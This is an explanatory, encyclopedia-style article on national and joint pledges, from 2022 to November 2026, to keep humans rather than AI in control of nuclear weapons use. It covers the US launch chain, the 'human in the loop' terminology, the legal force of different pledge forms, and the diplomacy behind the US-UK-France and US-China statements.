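# Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use

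## What is a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons?

A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons is a government's public commitment that people, not machines, will decide whether to use them. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that the key states each affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. Governments started to make such commitments in 2022, as their armed forces used artificial intelligence (AI) for more of their work. According to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom have all affirmed the principle in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements.

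The wording of these pledges differs from state to state, and the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or on limits to what AI may do in nuclear operations. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states broadly agree that humans should keep control but have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight. The actions that might qualify are easiest to see by following a launch decision from beginning to end.

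### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best documented in public. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of the US Congress, has published an outline of it. In a case where the United States believes that missiles are on their way, it runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, and computers process the signals.
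2. Military staff assess whether the signs amount to an attack.
3. The president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and other military leaders, who describe the possible attack and explain the options.
4. The president decides. A military aide who is always close by carries a case, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of them or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, to prepare another.
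5. The president proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes that are unique to him, and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.
6. Strategic Command passes the order on, and crews prepare and launch the weapons.

The US president may ask for advice before ordering a nuclear strike but does not need the consent of military commanders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch, not the chain of command. Service members must obey legal orders, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal. A US promise that a human will make the decision therefore describes an arrangement that already existed, in which the president alone decides.

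That person may have very little time. Long-range missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in perhaps half that. To fire before an attack damages its weapons or its command system, the United States would have to complete all six steps in that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war?* likewise describes a system that prioritizes speed in carrying out the president's decision.

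Not every launch decision would have to be made this quickly. US submarines might survive an attack on US territory, so the president could wait and respond later. The president could also order the use of nuclear weapons before anyone had fired one at the United States, and would then face no deadline from an incoming missile. Critics of prompt launch point to the false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War, and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that no president or adviser is likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. The two sides disagree about how people handle a doubtful warning under a deadline, which is also where a machine's help would matter most, whether it made the decision better or worse.

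Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the specialist term for the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry orders to the forces. The American version consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the Defense Department is now replacing many of them. Software is already used for warning, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists processing systems alongside the radars and satellites. It can also fail, as in 1983, when the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system malfunctioned and reported an American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, discounted the alert because he knew the system was new and untested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. AI could also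 be used in other parts of NC3. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) identifies uses that include planning and predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will need repair. Decision-support systems, which sort information and suggest courses of action to commanders, are more contentious. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) treats them as a new route to nuclear escalation. Such a system could influence steps two and three without being involved in step four.

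### In, on and out of the loop

Most of the pledges take their terms from a debate about conventional weapons that find their own targets. The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon system selects and attacks a target, and "in", "on" or "out of" the loop describes a person's role in that cycle.

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person has chosen or approved the action. The Arms Control Association attributes to the US Defense Department a 2012 definition under which the weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The department's best-known policy of that year, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contains neither that wording nor the phrase "in the loop". Its near equivalent is a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which is meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. A missile that homes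 in by itself on an aircraft a pilot has picked out is one example.

A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The 2012 directive calls such a system a human-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun, which has protected US Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980, comes close to this when its operator switches it to automatic because there are more incoming threats than a person can track.

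The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches the three popular labels to the directive's categories. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further human intervention.

The Defense Department deliberately leaves the phrase "human in the loop" out of its directive on autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains why in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive requires an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before the weapon is launched. He argues that the phrase implies that someone supervises each weapon continuously, which is untrue even of many ordinary guided missiles. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he finds the phrase awkward but defensible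 because the weapons are uniquely destructive and governments need to be clear that decisions on their use belong at the highest level.

The phrase "a human in the loop" is awkward when applied to nuclear weapons. In conventional use, the loop joins one operator to one weapon. For nuclear weapons it has to cover the whole sequence from satellite to missile crew, which involves many people and machines, and the phrase doesn't specify which human is meant or at which step. Human control also has to be exercised before launch, since no crew can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

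Another phrase from the same debate, "meaningful human control", is meant to exclude control that is only a formality, but states have not agreed on a definition. The United States and Russia have long opposed the phrase, one of the few points in this subject on which they agree. Horowitz writes that the US government objects because the phrase suggests more supervision than many existing weapons have. Russia argues that it has no clear definition in international law.

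### Declaratory policy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would use its weapons. Its declaratory policy, its war plans and what its forces can do need not match, and outsiders usually see only the first clearly. The most familiar example of declaratory policy is no first use, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. The United States has never made that promise. It practises what the Congressional Research Service calls calculated ambiguity, leaving adversaries unsure what would provoke a nuclear response.

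Pledges of human control are also part of declaratory policy, but they concern who or what decides to use nuclear weapons, while no-first-use pledges concern the circumstances in which a state would use them. A president who ordered a nuclear first strike on his own judgment would break a no-first-use pledge but keep a pledge of human control.

States have made many of these pledges through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) process. The treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Diplomats call them "the five powers". The treaty's other members commit to not having nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, so they make their statements elsewhere.

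The parties meet in review conferences, normally every five years, to examine how the treaty is working. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until August 2022, and the next took place in 2026. One or more states can set out a position in a working paper, and a state can describe its own conduct in a national report. The conference adopts its conclusions by consensus, which is hard to reach, but states can submit these documents without anyone's consent, so the conference is a convenient place to record a promise. The United States, France and Britain made their pledge in a working paper in 2022, and Russia did so in its national report in 2026.

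### Whom a pledge binds

A pledge of this kind can take four forms, which differ in who has to keep it and who can respond to a breach.

A unilateral declaration, such as a published strategy or a diplomat's statement, commits only the government that makes it. A later government can replace it, and other states can protest but have no procedure for enforcing it. But in 1974 the International Court of Justice, ruling on cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought over French nuclear tests in the Pacific, held that a public declaration can legally bind a state if the state intends to be bound. Applying that ruling to a pledge of human control would require evidence of such an intention, and a sentence in a policy review is weak evidence.

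In a joint political statement, two or more governments make the same commitment. They may publish a common text, or each may issue its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout, and these can differ. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 is the best-known pledge of this type. It creates no legal duty, so neither side can take the other to court. But each has grounds to complain if the other breaks the pledge, which it would not have if the other had made the pledge alone.

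A statute binds the officials of the state that passes it, and a foreign government has no claim under it. In the United States, Congress is the main enforcer because it can withhold money and demand information. For example, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive on autonomous weapons, and must report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal year 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers. Congress legislated on nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, but that section states US policy on what the use of AI should not compromise, which is weaker than a prohibition or a ban on funding.

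A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it, even after their governments change, unless they withdraw under its terms. It can also provide for inspections and exchanges of data. But no police force enforces it, and a state that catches another cheating can do little except suspend its own obligations or retaliate. Treaties can also expire, as New START, the last treaty that limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in February 2026. The NPT is a treaty, but submitting a working paper to an NPT conference does not give the paper treaty force.

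### The main pledges, 2022 to November 2026

None of the pledges so far is a treaty, and only one is a statute. The entries up to the 2026 review conference are based on the Arms Control Association's factsheet.

The evidence for the last entry is weaker. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, concern major military action and do not mention nuclear weapons by name. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in which Xi called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. More than a week after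 the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The declaration on nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting is not among the pledges because the full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has no clause on AI or human control.

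| Date | Who | Where | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Unilateral declaration |
| August 2022 | United States, France, United Kingdom | Working paper for the NPT review conference | Joint political statement |
| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | Unilateral declaration |
| September 2024 | A group of states including the United States, United Kingdom, France and Pakistan | "Blueprint for Action", summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, South Korea | Joint political statement |
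| November 2024 | United States and China (Biden and Xi) | Leaders' meeting in Lima, Peru | Joint political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Section 1638, defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | Statute |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control | Unilateral declaration, on weapon systems in general |
| February 2026 | India | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | Unilateral declaration |
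| 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT review conference | Unilateral declaration |
| 2026 | France | National report to the NPT review conference | Unilateral declaration, recalling the 2022 paper |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT review conference | Unilateral declaration |
| 19 November 2026 | United States and China (Trump and Xi) | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China | Understanding on military AI in general, which Bessent made public |

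## What did the United States, Britain and France promise in 2022?

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The promise is one sentence in a three-page working paper for that year's NPT review conference. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed something similar the year before, and Britain had already made its own version of the promise.

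### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the commission mainly to work out how the United States could keep a technological advantage in AI. The commission released a draft of its final report at the beginning of January 2021 and discussed it at a plenary meeting on 25 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The commissioners voted unanimously for the final version and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021). The recommendation on nuclear weapons has the same wording in both versions.

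In the final text of the NSCAI chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners asked the US government to declare publicly that only humans, and never "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They wanted the declaration in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. They also wanted Washington to press Russia, China and other, unnamed nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

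The commissioners presented all this as existing policy. They cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook, under which any use of nuclear weapons requires "the explicit authorization of the President". They argued that a public declaration would ease rivals' fears of a surprise attack by an AI-enabled system and give them a reason to make the same promise. In a footnote, they wrote that AI should still help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors, which might expose false alarms.

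The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises could help anyway, because a government that is confident its rivals are not building risky automated launch systems has less reason to build one itself. This reasoning assumes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, and abandons restraint mainly out of fear. The commissioners called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", which does not quite fit, because in that game each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so confidence in the other's restraint changes nothing. Whether launch automation is an assurance game depends on why a government would automate. The commissioners acknowledged that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement was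 unlikely to change those leaders' minds.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the commissioners were much less willing to accept promises that nobody can check. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, and in the January draft NSCAI argued that compliance was impossible to verify and that commitments from states such as Russia or China would probably be "empty ones". One difference is that a ban would have taken away weapons the United States wanted, while the nuclear promise required it to change nothing.

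The draft also has a plan in case Russia and China refuse. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make the commitment, and public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a system, the "dead hand", to automate launch authorisation. If neither country agreed, the commissioners wanted a "strong international pressure campaign" to condemn them, so the proposal could be useful to Washington even if it was rejected.

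### Britain's promise of June 2022

Of the three governments, Britain made its pledge first. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 15 June 2022, the UK government promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. It strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

The strategy warned that AI might encourage "machine-speed escalation" in a crisis, but said it might also give leaders better information and so reduce the risk of a miscalculation. It therefore left room for AI in the nuclear system and promised only that people would stay in control of the weapons. The strategy described human control as "political", which neither the commission nor the later joint paper did. It does not define the word, which seems to place control with ministers, above both the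 armed forces and the machines.

Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the Labour government that took office in 2024, repeated the previous Conservative government's promise almost word for word in a reply about AI in nuclear operations, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

### The joint working paper

Six weeks after the British strategy, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper to the NPT review conference, which was to open in New York on 1 August. The paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, is dated 29 July 2022 and numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70. (The delayed conference kept "2020" in its name.) The three governments wrote that they were illustrating how they carried out the statement of 3 January 2022, in which the leaders of all five powers had affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won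 and must never be fought.

In the same opening paragraph, the three governments condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and called on it to recommit to the January principles "in words and deeds". Russia had joined the January statement about seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

The rest of the paper covers arms control, risk reduction and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The promise of human control is item vii in a list of nine under risk reduction. In it, the three governments undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They presented the list as elements that the review conference "could endorse", so they were proposing the clause for all the treaty's members as well as committing themselves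 to it.

The paper never mentions AI. The Arms Control Association and others treat the clause as a pledge about AI, which is reasonable given where the idea came from. But read literally, the clause applies to any automatic system, however old.

Less than eight months earlier, all five powers (the "P5") had submitted their own paper on the same subject, *Strategic risk reduction* (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.33, 7 December 2021). It contains no reference to human control or AI, but it has counterparts to several of the other items in the 2022 list.

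| Item in the 2022 paper of the three powers | Counterpart in the 2021 paper of the five powers |
|---|---|
| i. Preserving the record of non-use since 1945 | None |
| ii. Dialogue among nuclear-armed states and with others | Yes |
| iii. Openness about policy, doctrine and budgets | In part: doctrine and policy, not budgets |
| iv. Not targeting any other state's territory | Yes, in nearly the same words |
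| v. Procedures that give leaders time to decide in a crisis | In part: crisis tools that increase decision time |
| vi. Keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control | In part: safety and security |
| vii. Human control of critical actions | None |
| viii. Secure communication channels between capitals | Yes |
| ix. Research on verifying disarmament | None |

The idea was also missing from draft commitments that specialists in the treaty had been discussing that autumn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, had been convening officials from more than 20 countries since 2018 to find promises that states could make at the conference. NTI's *Global Enterprise to Strengthen Nonproliferation and Disarmament Joint Voluntary Commitments (JVCs)* (2021) has four options on risk reduction, covering the avoidance of nuclear use, disarmament, crisis management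 and talks on doctrine. The commission's report and the British strategy were both about AI, so the clause probably came into NPT diplomacy from work on AI.

### "Consistent with long-standing policy"

Item vii opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", a phrase that appears in no other item on the list. The three governments thus presented their promise as a description of how they already worked.

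Public documents support part of that claim. The Pentagon handbook that the commission cited does so for the United States, where only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The same is true in France. France's March 2025 report to a preparatory session for the next review conference describes control of its weapons as strictly political and backed by strict legal procedures. It says the president has the power to set the readiness of the forces and to order their use. Britain had put its commitment to human political control in writing only six weeks before the joint paper.

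All of these texts concern who is in charge. The joint clause also covers actions that inform the decision and actions that carry it out. These would include the work of the staff who assess a warning, which neither the handbook's sentence nor the French paragraph mentions. For actions that inform or carry out the decision, outsiders have little more than the governments' word that the policy was long-standing.

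The promise was easy to make because it continued existing practice, so no one had to redesign a system or retrain a crew. The commission had likewise recommended a public statement to "cement and highlight existing U.S. policy". A later government that wanted to automate one of these steps could still find the wording awkward, because it would be abandoning a policy that its predecessors had called long-standing.

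### Three powers instead of five

The three governments called their paper a set of principles for "Nuclear Weapon States", a category that also includes Russia and China. On the day the conference opened, ministers of the UK, US and France (2022) said in a joint statement that the paper described responsible practices for such states and illustrated how their own governments would carry out the January statement. They did not explain why Russia and China were not involved, or say whether they had invited either.

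Russia could hardly have signed a document that accused it of waging an unlawful war. China's absence is harder to explain, because the paper does not criticise China. However, two of its requests would have been difficult for Beijing. The three governments called on all relevant states to join them in moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons, and they encouraged other states to match their openness about nuclear budgets and modernisation plans. Three months later the Pentagon publicly urged China to adopt such a moratorium and complained of its lack of transparency. By signing the paper, China would have accepted American positions on both points. That these requests explain China's absence is an inference from the documents, and the drafters may have had other reasons for issuing the paper without China.

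The commission had wanted Russia and China above all to make this promise, but the three governments put it in a paper that Russia could not endorse without condemning itself. Russia would have to make the promise separately, as it did in 2026. The paper fits better with the commission's other idea, using the issue to put pressure on rivals, though the three governments criticized Russia's war and nuclear threats and did not mention its command system.

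### The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022

The United States restated the promise alone on 27 October 2022, when the Pentagon published its unclassified Nuclear Posture Review with the new National Defense Strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The commission had asked for a declaration in the review. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

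The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, which also does not mention AI. In that paragraph, the Pentagon said that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that several layers of control guard against a mistaken launch, and that the forces can absorb a first strike and so do not depend on firing under attack. The promise of human control was another such reassurance. It uses the phrase "in the loop", which the Pentagon avoids in its directive on autonomous weapons.

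The American sentence shares its central phrase, "all actions critical to informing and executing", with the joint paper. In the same paragraph of the review, the Pentagon described a process "allowing the President sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Item v of the joint list closely matches that sentence and contains the same words, with "leaders" in place of "the President". The drafters must have worked from one text to write the other, or used a common source for both.

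The American version may well be older, though it was published later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review* notes that the Pentagon gave Congress a classified version in March 2022 and held back the public one, probably because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the classified version already contained the sentence on human control, the Americans probably brought it to the joint paper four months later, and the three governments replaced "the President" with terms that suited all of them. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the classified text is secret. Item ii, on dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons, seems to be British, since the British strategy of June 2022 has nearly the same sentence in the paragraph that promises human control.

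The three governments wrote of "sovereign decisions" rather than the president's decisions, and this wording leaves each of them to decide alone. France holds to this strictly. At the 2026 conference, it used its right of reply to tell other delegations that its offer of "forward deterrence" to European partners did not involve sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution.

### The American and French reports of 2026

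The next review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). By then Donald Trump was president again, and it was unclear whether his administration stood by the 2022 sentence on human control. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had told senators on 3 March that he did not plan a formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. That policy dates from 2018, before the Pentagon published the sentence.

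According to the Arms Control Association, the administration said in its national report to the conference that the United States would "retain" a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". This is the Biden administration's sentence with small changes. The largest change is the removal of the words "all actions critical to".

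The report's date is slightly uncertain. The association dates it to May 2026 but also says it came out before the conference, which opened in April. The United States told the conference that it had "recently released" the report and had held a side event on it the day before, so the report probably came out shortly before or during the conference.

The American position may change again. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its guidance on nuclear employment, as part of a Nuclear Strategy Review, to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. The review could repeat the national report's sentence, amend it or leave it out.

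According to the Arms Control Association, France recalled the joint commitment of August 2022 in its report for the 2026 conference, in a section headed "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". France made no new promise in the report, but it placed the commitment alongside its older principle that the president alone decides. In the corresponding paragraph of its report a year earlier, France had mentioned only the president's authority.

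In 2022, the three governments offered their clause for the whole conference to endorse. But in the 2026 negotiations on a final document, ICAN France (2026), the French branch of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, found that negotiators had weakened a late draft's references to human control over nuclear weapons and to the risks of AI.

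## How did the United States and China reach their statement of November 2024?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China had never said this together, and China had avoided saying it alone. The two governments took about a year to agree on the one-sentence statement. Most public information about the talks comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, so parts of this account rely on one side's recollection.

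### The pledge that did not come in 2023

In June 2023, Sullivan publicly suggested that the nuclear powers could agree on limits to AI, such as requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He gave few details.

Biden and Xi were due to meet on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. Four days earlier, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads, and in autonomous weapons such as drones. Their article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources.

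Other observers doubted that the two countries would make a pledge. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, said he would be "shocked" by one. He had heard that the two sides might set up a working group on AI, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about US technology controls. The US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum told reporters he did not expect an agreement on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

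As the doubters had expected, the two countries did not announce an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons at Woodside. Biden said after the meeting that experts from both countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI, but neither he nor the White House summary linked AI to nuclear weapons. An opinion article in The Hill the following June claimed that Biden had raised the nuclear issue with Xi at Woodside. Sullivan has said only that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside".

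In the same week, the United States was retreating from the nuclear clause elsewhere. In February 2023 the State Department had published a political declaration on the military use of AI, which repeated the promise of human control that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. By November it had removed the promise. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that consultations had shown it needed much more discussion. She said she did not want it to become "a stumbling block" for states that might endorse the rest of the declaration.

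Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests one reason Beijing might have held back at Woodside. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop, so it would have given up nothing by repeating the promise with China. Beijing would have been making a new commitment, which may have made the deal less attractive to it.

Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested a different obstacle in comments to Breaking Defense. He said that Chinese diplomacy was still focused on countering American efforts to set standards for AI, especially for military uses. He added that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices on the grounds that responsibility is a political label with no objective meaning.

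### Three sets of talks

During the following year the two governments dealt with each other on nuclear weapons and AI through separate channels, with very different results.

Arms control talks produced almost nothing. On 6 November 2023, shortly before Woodside, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department. According to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and reduce the risk of clashes in space. None of the three proposals concerned human control of nuclear weapons. China gave no substantive answer and declined a second meeting.

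In February 2024 Sun made his own proposal, an agreement on no first use of nuclear weapons. In an interview published as *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024), Stewart said she had many questions about it, including how China could reconcile its no-first-use policy with its rapid nuclear build-up. Each government was thus asking for a promise that the other was unwilling to discuss on the terms offered.

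The second channel ran between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. They met in Bangkok in January 2024 and made progress towards opening an AI dialogue in the spring, according to Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

On 2 May, twelve days before that dialogue opened, the State Department publicly asked for the pledge. Paul Dean, a senior official in its arms control bureau, recalled the promise that the United States had made with Britain and France. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*.

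US officials then played down what the AI talks would achieve. One told reporters the talks would not aim at "any particular deliverables", The Washington Times (2024) reported. A spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority, according to Liang and Kuramitsu.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology on the National Security Council, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America and Oceania department, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' (2024) translation of the Chinese readout.

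The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the agencies that took part. They included the US Commerce Department and the Chinese ministries for science and for industry, but neither country's defence ministry. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons. The participants were better suited to discussing civilian technology than launch procedures.

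After the first US-China intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to US "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The official Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), describes the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive".

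Four people who attended gave a bleaker description two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, as Bishop had heard they would. Sullivan concedes that the session had no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

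### Did China refuse in Geneva?

Reports that China rejected the pledge in Geneva go back to a conference in Washington on 24 June 2024. According to The Washington Times, Chhabra disclosed there that China did not accept the American position and had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks. But this is the newspaper's paraphrase. In the sentences it quotes directly, Chhabra says only that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should sign up to that principle.

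The Hill's opinion article and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) still treated the claim as a White House disclosure. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), published after Lima, casts doubt on whether the Geneva delegations discussed the issue at all. China clearly had not agreed by June, but it is uncertain whether its delegates formally refused, changed the subject or never received a precise proposal.

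At the same conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful. He said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that would limit its growing arsenal but might be willing to discuss other nuclear issues, including AI.

### From Beijing to Lima

Sullivan met Wang again in Beijing in August 2024. The two sides agreed to continue their cooperation on AI, according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, though they made little visible headway on their main disputes.

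Two weeks later, about 60 of the roughly 100 countries at the summit on military AI in Seoul adopted the "Blueprint for Action", promising to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign, as AFP reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

Just over two months later, Xi agreed to the Lima sentence when he hosted Biden at his hotel for their last meeting as presidents. Donald Trump had already won the US election and would take office in January.

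Sullivan briefed reporters that day, as recorded in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He called the principle a good place to start reducing nuclear risk and said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could fail to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter asked what had changed since Seoul, Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making. In answer to another question, he said he had no assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

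### The two readouts

The two governments published separate readouts of Biden and Xi's meeting rather than a joint text, and both readouts contain the sentence on nuclear weapons. The American readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version of the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The Chinese original is a dispatch from Lima by Han and Yang, two reporters for the state news agency Xinhua.

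| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden and Xi "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons") |
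| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate internationally, promote AI for good | Cooperate internationally, promote AI for good | As in the ministry's English version |
| AI in the military | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Nothing |

The two governments' English versions are identical from "the need to maintain" onwards, which suggests that officials had agreed on the phrase in advance. The Chinese version is slightly ambiguous. It can mean either keeping the decision on nuclear use under human control or upholding an existing decision that humans control nuclear use. The ministry's English version follows the first reading, but both readings keep humans in control.

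Neither government mentioned AI in the sentence about nuclear weapons. Both placed that sentence in a paragraph about AI, and Han and Yang made it the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, so the context makes its purpose clear. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a separate short item from Xinhua, makes the contrast with machines explicit by saying that the presidents stressed human control "instead of AI". Journalists also made the contrast, as in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

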